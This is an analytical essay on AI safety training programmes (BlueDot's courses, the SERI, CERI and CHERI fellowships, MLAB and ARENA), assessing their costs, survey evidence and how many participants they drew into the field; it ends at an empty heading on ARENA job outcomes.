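The organisers first reviewed the application forms, which asked for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and career plans. From these they judged that 18 people were already working on AI safety when they were admitted. They then checked LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for all 342 people, looking for signs of work motivated by AI safety. They also sent alumni a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 now worked on AI safety roughly full time.

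BlueDot published this as a rise from 5% to 37%, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. The error is small, though the percentage has become one of the best-known figures about training in this field.

Subtracting the original 18 leaves 105 people. On their application forms, 85 of these had said they wanted to work in AI safety and had some idea of how to do so. The organisers claimed only to have helped them find useful work sooner and do it better. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. The organisers compared those plans with what the 20 had done since, read their survey answers, and concluded that most would not be in the field without the course.

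At £440 each, 342 students cost £150,480. The price of an additional worker depends on which group the course gets credit for.

| Who counts as an additional worker | People | Share of those admitted | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field after the course | 105 | 31% | £1,433 |
| Only those who had no earlier plan to enter it | 20 | 6% | £7,524 |

The higher cost estimate is the more reasonable of the two, but it is still a little low. The organisers counted all 20 people in their conclusion, but wrote in another place that *most* of them would be working elsewhere without the course. If "most" means 15, the course cost about £10,000 for each of those 15.

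The 6% conversion rate is near the bottom of the 5–10% range that Arb Research estimated for AI Safety Camp. The cost per conversion, roughly $10,000, is a little below Arb's main range of $12,000 to $30,000. However, Arb counted researchers, while BlueDot counted anyone working full-time in AI safety, so the seminar's apparent cost advantage may come from the broader definition.

### How much of the rise belongs to the course

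Reading profiles depends less on who answers a survey, but someone has to decide whether a job at an AI company, say, counts as safety work, and in this case the people deciding had run the course. They published no rules for such cases, no response rate for the survey, and no check by an outsider. The 123 could leave out alumni with empty LinkedIn pages and include some who describe ordinary jobs in fashionable terms. The 18 came from application forms and the 123 from a wide search plus a survey, so a more thorough search in 2022 might have found more than 18.

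A bigger problem is that the follow-up, like Arb's study of AI Safety Camp, had no comparison group. EA Cambridge turned away about 108 applicants, but the organisers did not report what happened to them. Those applicants were presumably weaker on average than the people admitted, though other study designs could account for that difference. Judging by the previous round, most participants were in their mid-twenties, and many people of that age finish a degree and start their first proper job within two years, whatever courses they take.

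Those two years were also unusual for AI safety. In 2021 Erwan wanted to warn participants that there were few jobs and that a career in the field wouldn't suit everyone. By 2024 the organisers were writing that graduates had far more opportunities. In between, ChatGPT had appeared, and newspapers and politicians had started discussing AI risk. Anyone who applied to an alignment course in January 2022 with a tentative plan and no job was well placed to benefit from these changes, with or without the course. A participant who replied to Clifford had become much more motivated while taking a later round, but found it hard to separate the course's influence from that of recent events.

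The field's growth also weakens the claim about the 20. They had no plan to work in AI safety, but they were interested enough to apply to spend two months reading about it. Some might well have moved into the field in 2023 even without the course, when so many others did.

The course still deserves some credit for the 85, because plenty of people with a tentative plan never act on it. If a fifth of the 85 would have gone into other work without the course, that adds 17 people to the 20, and the cost falls to about £4,100 each. Nobody knows whether a fifth is right. The follow-up shows that a large share of the people who took the course early were working in the field two years later, but not how many were there because of the course. Bernardi has since written much the same about courses in general, saying that people take them because they are already interested, "so you'll never know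 the counterfactual".

### BlueDot Impact

The organisers left EA Cambridge in 2022 to concentrate on courses. They had already tried the same format on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products). Erwan founded BlueDot Impact with Bernardi and Will Saunter. Erwan had been executive director of EA Cambridge, according to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022). BlueDot Impact announced that its purpose was to get more people to work on pressing problems "in an informed way". Bernardi had earlier left a job at a technology company to do independent research on a grant. After spending four years getting to the forefront of the field, he thought that others needed a faster way in.

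BlueDot Impact planned to teach biosecurity, and a Canadian company called BlueDot already tracked infectious diseases. The new organisation had discussed the clash with the company and decided to keep the name. One commenter who had both BlueDots in their professional network was "a little annoyed" by the choice.

Finding facilitators had been one of the main limits on growth. For the early 2022 round, EA Cambridge offered them £800 each, which it also advertised as $1,000, for two to three hours a week over eight weeks. The organisers still ended up sending last-minute messages to people they knew. By 2024 BlueDot was hiring teaching fellows, who worked at least half time and led five to ten courses each. Candidates had to lead a mock discussion before BlueDot hired them. Teaching fellows got far more practice than a student who led one group for one summer, and that practice probably improved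 the discussions more than any change to the readings.

BlueDot also automated most of the administration. In 2022, two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one of them then worked on logistics for three months. By 2024, software checked applicants against set criteria, formed the groups, and let participants switch groups when their availability changed. Running a course then took about a fifth of one person's time. The software also recorded attendance, which the organisers had mostly guessed at in 2022. Staff could therefore break up a failing group and move its members to livelier ones.

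Open Philanthropy paid for much of the expansion. It recommended £1.2 million in 2023, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz make grants. In August 2024 it recommended £3.9 million over two years, although Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)* records that the funder changed this to about $2.5 million in February 2025. In June 2025 Good Ventures listed a grant of $25.6 million for three years of general support.

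The courses remain free, but they are shorter and more intensive than the original. In July 2026 BlueDot Impact was offering most of them either over five weeks or in five days of about five hours each, in groups of about eight. Most people now begin with AGI Strategy, which requires no technical background, and then choose a course in technical safety, governance or biosecurity. Other groups can also teach the material. For example, AI Safety Montréal's AGI Strategy course brings together 10 to 12 people on five Monday evenings in November and December 2026, a format quite close to what Ngo and Erwan first had in mind for Cambridge.

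In April 2026, BlueDot Impact said it had trained over 7,000 people. It gave the total as over 5,000 in July and over 10,000 in November. The July figure is probably out of date, because it appeared beside a fundraising total of $35 million, and BlueDot had already reported $34 million around the end of 2025. By late November 2026, the fundraising total was $71 million. The staff had grown from five people to 20 in about a year, and BlueDot planned to have 50 within another 12 months.

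BlueDot now does more than run courses. Around the end of 2025, it estimated that about 2,000 people worked full time on AI safety and argued that the world needed 100,000 by 2030. It began looking for experienced entrepreneurs who could start organisations and hire others, and set up a $1 million fund alongside the AGI Strategy course. By November 2026 it had awarded $12.6 million in grants to people changing careers or starting projects. It had also moved its headquarters to San Francisco and begun to run in-person programmes, including a four-day Context Week for people deciding how to contribute. The 2022 follow-up is therefore a poor guide to what BlueDot achieves now, since someone who takes a course and then receives $50,000 to leave a job has had very different help from someone who joined a weekly video call.

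In November 2026, BlueDot Impact said that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course". It did not define an impactful role or estimate how many graduates would have found one anyway. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, about as many as the two to three thousand who Erwan estimated in October were working full time on making AI go well. But 80,000 Hours counted only nearly 1,000 alumni in the field. Either the 25% describes only some of the courses, or many of the impactful roles are outside AI safety.

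## Summer research fellowships at Stanford, Cambridge and in Switzerland

In 2020 and 2021, groups at Stanford, in Cambridge and in Switzerland began paying students to spend a summer doing research on existential risk. Each fellow worked full time for eight to ten weeks on a project about AI, pandemics, nuclear war or climate change, with advice from a mentor. The fellowships cost far more per person than the courses. In 2022 the stipend alone was $6,000 to $7,500, compared with £440 per student for AGI Safety Fundamentals.

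### How the three began

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of an undergraduate class on preventing human extinction. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, emailed Paul Edwards, a new Stanford hire he had never met, and asked if he wanted to teach it. Edwards, who had worked on climate change for 30 years and on computers in nuclear war before that, agreed immediately. By its second year the class had about 100 students. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), the initiative launched in May 2020 with money from Open Philanthropy for 10 to 20 summer projects at $7,500 each.

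Applicants that first summer had to find their own mentor and write a proposal. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the president of Stanford's effective altruism group, helped design the programme and was amazed by the number of detailed applications. Climate change was the most common topic. Open Philanthropy's support for SERI totalled over $1.5 million by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Open Philanthropy made one grant of $210,000 through a Berkeley charity to pay fellows, enough for 28 stipends of $7,500. MATS, the mentored programme in alignment research, also began at SERI.

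Nandini Shiralkar, a student at Trinity College, started the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) fellowship during the pandemic. The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI), founded by Naomi Nederlof, limited its 2021 programme to students at Swiss universities and Swiss students abroad.

### The 2022 rounds

By 2022 the three programmes were similar enough to compare, although they chose and housed their fellows quite differently.

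| | SERI | CERI | CHERI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 325 | about 650 | about 80 |
| Participants | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| Share admitted | 10% | 4% | 26% |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Stipend | $7,500 | £5,600 (about $7,060) | 6,000 Swiss francs (about $6,000) |
| Setting | 12 in person, 21 remote | Living and working together in Cambridge | Together for the first week and last weekend, otherwise mostly remote |

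SERI's in-person fellows worked in Berkeley. SERI could not help with visas, so it offered international applicants only the remote version of the fellowship (SERI 2022). CERI housed its fellows in a Cambridge college and gave them a shared office. More than 60% of them were undergraduates.

CERI's application included essay questions that took about two hours, and two people marked each application without knowing who had written it. At that rate, 650 applicants spent about 1,300 hours competing for 24 places, or 54 hours per place. When CERI's organisers announced their plans for 2023, one reader complained about this, saying they knew people who had spent more than five hours applying to such fellowships and never learned what was wrong with their applications. The organisers replied that the form was deliberately long because it also helped applicants explore the field, and that several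 had said they learned something from it. One successful applicant agreed, having used the form to turn a vague idea into a proposal. That is a good reason to ask for a proposal, but about 600 applicants wrote one and received no useful feedback.

Several of the mentors came from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the university. In one project that CSER describes, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied whether companies that make DNA to order could reliably spot requests for dangerous sequences. They compared checking each order against a list of known threats with using machine learning to predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do. Their work led to a policy briefing. In another project, Peter Rautenbach studied how machine learning in early-warning systems could raise the risk of nuclear war, for instance by producing false alarms that are hard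 to recognise.

### One survey for all three programmes

The organisers agreed on a common set of questions for that summer's fellows to answer at the beginning, middle and end of their fellowships. Three programmes with the same purpose were running at the same time, so differences between them might show which features mattered.

The groups were so small that a fellow's programme, subject and gender could often identify them. To get candid answers, the organisers asked each fellow to make up an anonymous code from personal details and enter it in every survey. They did not ask which programme people belonged to until the last survey. Many fellows skipped a survey or failed to reproduce their code, and the organisers threw out four sets of answers because two pairs of fellows had matching codes.

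Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one survey and 50 answered the last. The organisers could match only 29 of those 50 to a middle survey and 25 to a first one, so comparisons of the same person before and after cover about a third of the fellows, who were probably more conscientious than the rest. The person who analysed the answers had also helped design CERI's application process, but did not help run the fellowship from day to day.

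### Why commitment did not rise

The organisers asked fellows how likely they were to spend at least five years in a job closely related to reducing existential risk. The average answer at the start was about 0.8, and it did not measurably rise over the summer. Participants in AGI Safety Fundamentals had reported an increase, but their initial answers were lower.

The analyst first suggested a ceiling effect, since an estimate that starts at 0.8 has little room to rise. With so few matched answers, the survey could easily have missed an increase of a few points. The ceiling also limits how much the fellowships could have achieved. If 0.8 was accurate for all 78 fellows, about 62 would have spent five years in the field even if the summer had changed nobody's mind, so the fellowships could have persuaded at most the other 16, or about 20%. However, fellows first gave an estimate after winning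 a place, which may already have made a career in the field seem more realistic. The survey would miss that effect.

The ceiling and the selection of committed people are one explanation, because the programmes had chosen people who were already close to the ceiling. CHERI's fellows started markedly lower than the others. The analyst guessed that CHERI had too few applicants to fill its places with committed people. Nederlof replied that CHERI had also picked some applicants because they knew little about existential risk or effective altruism, on the theory that a committed applicant would probably get into a similar programme anyway. Most of these newcomers had found CHERI through Swiss university newsletters.

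Nederlof called them "high-risk/high-reward" applicants, and the survey answers fit that description. One CHERI fellow's likelihood of pursuing such a career rose more than anyone else's in the survey, but four others at CHERI became much less likely to pursue one.

The University of Chicago ran a similar fellowship that summer and advertised it only to its own students. About two thirds of the fellows were new to effective altruism or existential risk. The organiser reported that these newcomers came to see the work as dramatically more important, and that many said for the first time that they intended to do it. The organiser published no numbers, and people who begin knowing almost nothing about a subject are bound to report knowing more after a summer studying it. But Chicago's experience and the larger shifts at CHERI both suggest that a fellowship changes career plans mostly when it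 admits people who, unlike most SERI and CERI fellows, haven't yet settled on one.

The fellowships changed how people spent the summer. In the first survey, the organisers asked fellows what they would have done if they had been rejected. The most common answers were an internship unrelated to existential risk, studying or doing research alone, nothing career-related, and a job in effective altruism on another problem. Several of those who would have worked alone mentioned grants from people distributing money for the FTX Future Fund.

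### Research skills and contacts

Fellows named learning to do research as one of the most valuable parts of the programme, along with meeting people and becoming stronger candidates for academic jobs. On average, they rated their gain in research skills at 5.7, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. Yet their reported comfort with taking on a research project of a year or more was, on average, about the same at the end as at the beginning, because many had become slightly more comfortable and a few much less.

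A reader pointed out the contradiction. The analyst replied that fellows might have improved while also discovering how hard research is, or that they might not have improved but wanted to believe they had. Fellows in all three programmes gained more confidence in running an entrepreneurial project, such as starting a charity, than in doing research, even though they had spent the summer on research. Nobody asked the mentors, who could have said whether their fellows' work got better. Without their assessments, the 5.7 is weak evidence, since it partly depends on fellows imagining an internship they may never have done.

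The clearest difference in the survey between remote fellows and those who met in person was in the contacts they made. Fellows who worked remotely all summer felt comfortable asking about four people in their programme for a career favour, such as an introduction or advice on an application, compared with about ten for fellows who had met in person for at least part of the summer. Remote fellows expected to stay in touch with two others, and the rest with about five. CHERI had wanted to know whether a week and a weekend together would bring most of the benefit of a whole summer, and the answers to these two questions suggest that they did.

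Fellows were not randomly assigned to work remotely. Most remote fellows were at SERI, so the gap might partly reflect how SERI ran its remote programme. But SERI's visa rule sorted people by nationality rather than enthusiasm, so it is less likely that remote fellows made fewer friends because they cared less. The effect on contacts is therefore easier to believe than the effect on research skills. It is unknown whether anyone later asked for those favours or got a job through them.

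Fellows rated their enjoyment of the programmes at 8 or 9 out of 10, and all but two were happy with the pay. Enjoyment ratings can be a poor guide to a programme's value, however. One CERI fellow gave 7 out of 10 for enjoyment despite rating their gain in research skills at 1 out of 10 and reporting that they lost 200 hours, about half of a ten-week summer, to organisational problems.

### CERI becomes ERA

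In December 2022 CERI's organisers moved the fellowship into a new non-profit project, the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and left CERI as a student group. One reason was that people confused the names of similar groups, which ERA listed as SERI, CERI, CHERI, BERI and LERI. A commenter thought it was a mistake to drop Cambridge from the name and lose the prestige. ERA replied that it might want to run fellowships elsewhere, and it kept Cambridge in the fellowship's title.

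ERA chose its 31 fellows for 2023 from more than 600 applicants, according to Trinity College Cambridge. Each fellow had a research manager, who helped them narrow their project and find a mentor before the summer began. There were seven managers, about one for every four or five fellows. This eased the shortage of mentors' time that also limited AI Safety Camp, because senior researchers with little time could still be useful if someone else kept the project moving.

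ERA held 34 talks and discussions in eight weeks. Fellows rated the knowledge they gained 8.4 out of 10 but research skills only 7.1, and many wanted more training in methods. ERA admitted that its attempts at such training had largely failed, partly because a project in mathematical AI theory and a study of treaties have few methods in common. Most of its planned networking events fell through because many researchers are away in August. Many fellows again said the other fellows were the best part of the programme.

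The organisers also tried to avoid pushing a single view. They invited speakers who were critical of effective altruism and told fellows in writing that ERA had no official position on most questions about existential risk. This partly answers the complaint that the field shuts out people who don't already agree with it.

By December 2023 ERA had received about $1.75 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance*. ERA expected to have supported just over 60 fellows by the end of summer 2023, including those from the CERI years. That works out to about $29,000 per fellow, though the real figure is likely lower because some of the money was probably for later rounds. By comparison, AI Safety Camp planned on $600 to $3,000 per participant.

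### Only AI

For 2024, ERA dropped biosecurity, nuclear war and climate change and took only AI projects. When a former research manager asked why, ERA said it was mainly because Cambridge had an unusual concentration of AI researchers who could act as mentors, and because ERA's AI alumni had done particularly well. As evidence of the alumni's success, it mentioned that four of the six it had profiled after the 2023 round were still working on AI safety. But when ERA published those profiles, it warned that they were not a representative sample.

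The former manager, who had supervised AI governance fellows, did not accept the comparison because the AI fellows had been more numerous and older on average, and some had years of work experience. AI jobs had also multiplied in the past year, while jobs in nuclear or climate risk had not. A second former manager, from the climate side, added that ERA had had only seven climate fellows, of whom perhaps three had been free to take a job for more than three months. In one of the other subjects, 75% of the 2022 fellows now had jobs or doctoral offers related to AI risk, about the same rate as for the AI fellows. Delaney, who spent the summer of 2022 on DNA screening, now works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

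The second manager agreed with ERA that junior people can find work in AI safety far more easily than in other areas of existential risk. But this also makes it more likely that they would have found the work without ERA, and the manager knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something similar. Fellows in other subjects were often less committed to existential risk when they arrived, so the programme may have made more difference to them. Nederlof described the same bet at CHERI. ERA's decision was a reasonable way to get more alumni into jobs, but nobody showed that it would bring in more people who would not otherwise have entered the field.

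ERA has since brought back part of what it dropped, through a separate eight-week programme on biological risks that advances in AI make worse, described in *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, the main fellowship now lasts ten weeks, pays £10,000 and takes people at any stage of their careers. The best fellows can stay for another six months or more on full funding.

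CHERI changed even more. In 2023 it brought its fellows to Geneva for all eight weeks and emphasised policy. It later became Pivotal Research, according to EA Forum's *Pivotal Research*, and its fellowship now runs for nine weeks in London. In April 2026 Pivotal advertised it as an AI safety programme that typically admits about 3% of applicants. CHERI had admitted 26% in 2022. Tobias H, writing for Pivotal, announced a separate biodefence fellowship for August to October 2026.

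SERI's fellowship has changed the least. CISAC, the Stanford centre that now hosts it, offered $8,000 for ten weeks in the summer of 2026, and the fellowship still covered all four risks (*Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*). It was open only to Stanford students, who had to be on campus. Students elsewhere can no longer use any of the three original programmes to study nuclear war or climate change as an existential risk, unless the project also involves AI.

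### Counting the alumni

ERA reports in *Alumni outcomes* that it has supported "200+ fellows" across its programmes. In a 2025 hiring document, it had counted just over 120 early-career researchers, including people it had reached through conferences. New cohorts probably explain much of the increase, but ERA may not have counted the same things both times.

ERA names 27 alumni who work on risks from advanced AI, about one in seven of the 200. They include staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, the RAND Corporation and Apollo Research. One works at Coefficient Giving, which funded the fellowship under its earlier name. The list is selective and partly out of date. It places Claire Dennis at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but a profile higher up the same page mentions a move to Microsoft. ERA does not say how many alumni left the field or how many it could not trace. Some may still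 be working towards a first job, since Christopher Clay, who compiled alumni profiles from nine fellowships, found that 29.8% of ERA's fellows had also done another fellowship.

Iyngkarran Kumar, a 2023 fellow who became a research assistant in AI forecasting, thought it "highly likely that I would not be working in my current position" without ERA. Before the fellowship, Kumar had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, organised a similar reading group at Durham University and written an undergraduate dissertation on interpretability. ERA may well have led to that particular job, but Kumar was already heading into AI safety.

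## Engineering bootcamps: MLAB, REMIX and ARENA

Engineering bootcamps use a few weeks of full-time programming to teach people how to build neural networks and examine their internals. In 2021 someone could finish AGI Safety Fundamentals and know the main arguments about alignment without knowing how to do either. In January 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in Berkeley, ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), which became the model for later bootcamps. Organisers in Oxford, Cambridge and London then reused its exercises, and the London bootcamp, ARENA, had run eight times by the summer of 2026.

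*ARENA 2.0*, O'Rourke and McDougall's report on the 2023 run, described hands-on engineering experience as a massive bottleneck for people starting a career in AI safety. Universities often didn't provide it. Participants said their undergraduate courses had not covered transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and other language models. People could study alone, but a beginner without a teacher can lose a day to an error that a teacher would spot quickly.

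### Four weeks in Berkeley

Redwood organised the first MLAB with Lightcone Infrastructure, another Berkeley non-profit. In their first announcement, they expected to invite about 20 people for three weeks, with an optional fourth, but 28 came. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded App Academy, a coding school Shlegeris had attended. Redwood planned a second run for about 40 people in August 2022.

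The organisers paid for almost everything, including participants' housing, food and travel to Berkeley from any country. For the first run they also provided desktop computers with the software already installed. Redwood looked for strong programmers who knew roughly a year's worth of university-level applied mathematics. Applicants filled in a form, took online tests and then talked to one of the staff. Anyone could apply, but Shlegeris warned that selection would strongly favour people who wanted to work on alignment or another part of effective altruism.

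Five or six days a week, participants usually had a lecture, some reading and about eight hours of pair programming. In pair programming, one person types while the other checks the code and thinks ahead, and they swap regularly. Both have to explain their reasoning aloud, which exposes misunderstandings early. Redwood paid teaching assistants to help pairs who were stuck, and expected the assistants to know the material already or have a free month to learn it. Shlegeris didn't expect everyone to finish everything, and preferred that participants understand part of a day's work well rather than rush through all of it.

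In the first week, participants learned PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks. They wrote a program that draws three-dimensional scenes, then an image-recognition network, and then a small copy of PyTorch itself. The copy had to include backpropagation, which calculates how much each number in a network contributed to an error. In the second week, on transformers, participants rebuilt the language models BERT and GPT-2 and adapted them to new tasks. In the third week they spread training across several processors, studied reinforcement learning and did more work on interpretability. The optional fourth week was for projects and conversations with alignment researchers.

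Shlegeris wanted people to build many small things instead of reading papers or trying to reproduce whole ones, because they would find out much sooner whether they had understood. When rebuilding BERT, for example, participants wrote the model's calculations themselves and then loaded the published weights, the numbers the model had learned in training. A mistake in the calculations would usually make the model produce nonsense, so participants found out the same afternoon.

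### A reward for full stops

Conmy's write-up of favourite parts of MLAB describes another exercise, which started with a language model that continues any text it receives. Given the words "Good morning", the model produced varied continuations, including a greeting to a family and the opening of a piece about music production. Conmy then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for the number of full stops it wrote.

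Afterwards, four of the ten continuations that Conmy published ended in long rows of full stops, as expected. The other six were about politics or government, although nobody had rewarded writing about politics. Conmy wondered whether news stories have shorter sentences and therefore more full stops, but didn't find that explanation convincing.

AGI Safety Fundamentals taught a similar lesson through readings on reward misspecification. In the exercise, participants experience the problem themselves when they choose a reward that looks harmless, get behaviour that nobody asked for and cannot explain it. Conmy found this eye-opening, and later joined Google DeepMind and gave talks on interpretability to ARENA's participants.

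### What Redwood got from MLAB

Participants rated the first run highly, according to Shlegeris. Many hadn't expected to like building things so much, and several who had worried that they knew too much or too little machine learning found the course useful. Participants were also surprised by how little of the main curriculum was about alignment. Shlegeris replied that alignment research on neural networks mostly needs the same skills as understanding them in general. He is probably right about the skills, but this also means that MLAB prepared its graduates about as well for making AI systems more powerful as for alignment research.

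Redwood also recruited through MLAB. It hired three of the 28 participants and three of the teaching assistants, and made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job elsewhere in effective altruism. About two thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work yet, so Redwood made offers to four of the roughly nine who could, a very good result for an employer. The offers are weaker evidence that MLAB brought anyone into the field, because Redwood had selected for people who already wanted to work in it.

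Redwood Research lists only two runs of MLAB, both in 2022, and says it has no plans for another, without giving a reason. A lack of money may have contributed, because the FTX Future Fund never paid the $6.6 million it had promised Redwood. Redwood also changed its research direction several times and laid off staff, so it may have needed fewer recruits. Even critics who thought poorly of Redwood's research considered MLAB a relative success.

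The critics were harsher about REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify the calculations inside a network that produce a particular behaviour. Redwood brought in between 30 and 50 junior people for a short internship and had them apply the field's methods to language models. The critics had gathered from conversations that many projects failed for lack of experienced supervision. The projects were open research questions, which take far more of a senior person's time than exercises with known solutions, where a teaching assistant can help several pairs. The critics also questioned whether it made sense to train so many people in this work when Redwood did not intend to pursue it for more than another six months.

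### ML Safety Scholars

In the summer of 2022, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, tried a cheaper format. Its Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme paid stipends but was entirely online, so it had no travel, housing or food costs. Woodside, who managed it, reported that 63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. The graduates came from 14 countries, and most were undergraduates.

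The programme lasted ten weeks, a week longer than planned. Students spent two weeks on machine learning in general, three on deep learning (the study of large neural networks) and three on safety, and could then do a final project. Much of the material already existed, including the lectures and exercises for the first two weeks, which came from an MIT course (*ML Safety Scholars Curriculum*). The Center added stipends, deadlines and teaching assistants. Each assistant held two office hours a week, for a total of 16, which implies eight assistants for 104 students.

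The office hours went well, but the weekly discussions did not. There were too few assistants to lead small groups, so they divided students into online breakout rooms and moved between them. Some students were in rooms where everyone else had their camera off and nobody would talk. AGI Safety Fundamentals had avoided this by giving each group its own facilitator.

About 39% of those who started did not finish. The most common reasons were personal, family or health problems (13 people) and wanting to spend the time on something else (12). Applicants had confirmed they were free for 30 to 40 hours a week, but many assumed this was an exaggeration. Eight of the dropouts had plagiarised, and at least two students seemed to have enrolled only to collect the stipend. Women were much more likely than men to drop out, and Woodside regretted not following up more with students who were falling behind,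 especially women.

Woodside's survey covered all the graduates, who had to complete it to get their last payment, but none of the dropouts. Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the programme had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said the opposite. Most said they wouldn't have taken part without the stipend, which is some evidence in favour of paying people to study, at least when they are students who need a summer income.

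The Center also set a final exam, the only test of learning that any of these bootcamps reported. Most students did well, according to Woodside, but the Center had no exam at the start for comparison, and 48% of graduates had taken an online machine-learning course before. Prior courses did not predict graduates' grades. Beginners may have caught up, or those who couldn't keep up may have already left.

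### How the exercises spread

MLAB's curriculum was not publicly available at first, and people who couldn't go to Berkeley kept asking for it. Several groups later ran smaller versions. In *Apply for the ML Winter Camp in Cambridge, UK*, Barnard, Hardie and colleagues offered a nine-day course in January that covered the first two weeks of the material, for people with little or no experience of machine learning. Rio P announced a two-week version in Oxford for about ten people, with two or three teaching assistants. It began with the same drawing program as MLAB and ended with reinforcement learning, but left out the days on spreading training across processors. The organisers paid for housing but not for travel from outside the UK.

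Callum McDougall attended the second MLAB in Berkeley, then quit a job to work on alignment full time, though not yet ready to apply for full-time positions. McDougall founded ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which combined MLAB's exercises with a deep-learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. The first run had only five full-time participants. For the second, in London in 2023, McDougall asked for strong programming skills and about a year of university mathematics, much the same background as Redwood had asked for.

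Unlike Redwood, ARENA published its exercises, which soon reached far more people than its classes did. By the time O'Rourke and McDougall wrote their report, more than 300 people had joined an online group for studying them. *ML4G 2.0* credits MLAB and ARENA as inspirations for ML for Good's bootcamp, which is for beginners and spends more time on strategy and governance. OAISI's *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* describes another two-week bootcamp for Oxford students, held in the summer of 2025, this time using material from ARENA.

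The Finnish Alignment Engineering Bootcamp, also held in the summer of 2025, showed how much the format depends on participants being in one place. Twelve people worked through ARENA's exercises online for five weeks, about half of them part time, and then met in Finland for a week of projects. The organisers tried to arrange pair programming, but it happened only a few times because participants lived in time zones from East Asia to California and worked at different speeds. The teacher found several participants very stressed and sometimes helped by cutting their workload.

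It was also precarious. The organisers decided to go ahead in mid-May and started in mid-June, at first without salaries. The teacher paid for the computing himself in small instalments. The credit ran out one night during the project week, and several people lost work their machines had been doing. Still, about 80 strong applications came in for 13 places after only two weeks of advertising, so there was plenty of demand for another ARENA.

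### ARENA in London

ARENA now lasts five weeks, and the first, on the basics of neural networks, is optional. Participants then spend a week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations, which are tests of what a language model can do and how it behaves. The last week is for a project and career advice. A typical day starts with a lecture at ten and ends at six, with about six hours of work, so ARENA is less intense than MLAB.

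Participants fill in a two-minute form each evening, and software uses their answers to pair them with people they work well with. They can call a teaching assistant by pressing a button in the chat program. Many in the eighth run thought pair programming was the best way to learn this material, but opinions differed more about it than about anything else. About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, and roughly as many praised them.

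ARENA has become harder to get into, with 571 applications for the eighth run against about 280 for the sixth. It selects for programming ability and for how likely someone is to work on safety instead of general AI development. Even so, a reader of the 2023 report remarked that ARENA seemed to have trained a cohort of "potential capabilities researchers". McDougall replied that the programme had chosen people who already knew and cared about alignment, and that their median estimate of their chance of a career in technical AI safety was over 70%. But one of the 2023 participants then wrote that they preferred alignment but might well work on capabilities the next year, because alignment had so little funding that they had gone months with little or no income.

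O'Rourke and McDougall called the 2023 run "quite expensive" and hoped to get most of its value on a much tighter budget, partly by moving to a shared office, the London Initiative for Safe AI. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) records a grant of £245,895. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records the next one, of £817,200, or about $1 million. If the second grant paid for only the three runs between April 2025 and February 2026, which had 84 participants, the cost was about £9,700 per participant. This is a rough guess, since some of the money may have gone to writing new exercises or to other runs.

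### What participants learned

ARENA asks participants to rate their skills out of ten before the first day and again on the last. These are the averages for the four most recent runs.

| Run | Applications | Participants | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 (April–May 2025) | about 350 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 |
| 6.0 (September–October 2025) | about 280 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 |
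| 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 |
| 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 |

People who spend a month programming neural networks with expert help surely get better at it, and their self-rated gains are similar from run to run. The exact size of those gains means little, because people's standards change as they learn. Some participants in the sixth run told ARENA that they hadn't realised at the start how much they had to learn. They had rated themselves too highly, so they improved more than their ratings show. After the seventh run, ARENA asked everyone how accurate their first ratings had been, and roughly equal numbers said too high, too low and about right.

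The eighth cohort gives another reason to treat self-ratings with caution. It had more people who had or were working towards a doctorate, and came from the largest pool of applicants so far, yet at the start it rated itself lower than the seventh in reinforcement learning and evaluations. ARENA did not think the cohort was weaker, and suggested that academics from other fields were especially conscious of what they had to learn. If so, the ratings depend partly on how modest participants are about their skills.

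ARENA also asks participants how confident they are at particular tasks. In the eighth run, average confidence in building a small transformer from scratch rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and 16 of the 26 participants gave themselves a ten. ARENA could check these ratings by giving participants an afternoon to build one. O'Rourke and McDougall had planned in 2023 to measure learning by something other than participants' own opinions, but the later reports still rely mainly on surveys. ARENA already gives applicants a coding test, so adding a practical test at the start and end of the course would not be a major change.

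Participants in ARENA's eighth run thought it would have taken them about 9.6 weeks to learn the four weeks of material alone. That is a saving of five or six weeks, assuming they would have kept going. One participant said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than speed. The estimated saving was smallest for evaluations, which participants thought they could have learned alone in 1.3 weeks. Their most frequent requests for new material included more on working with AI agents that write code. These agents may eventually change what is worth teaching people to build by hand.

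### Jobs after ARENA

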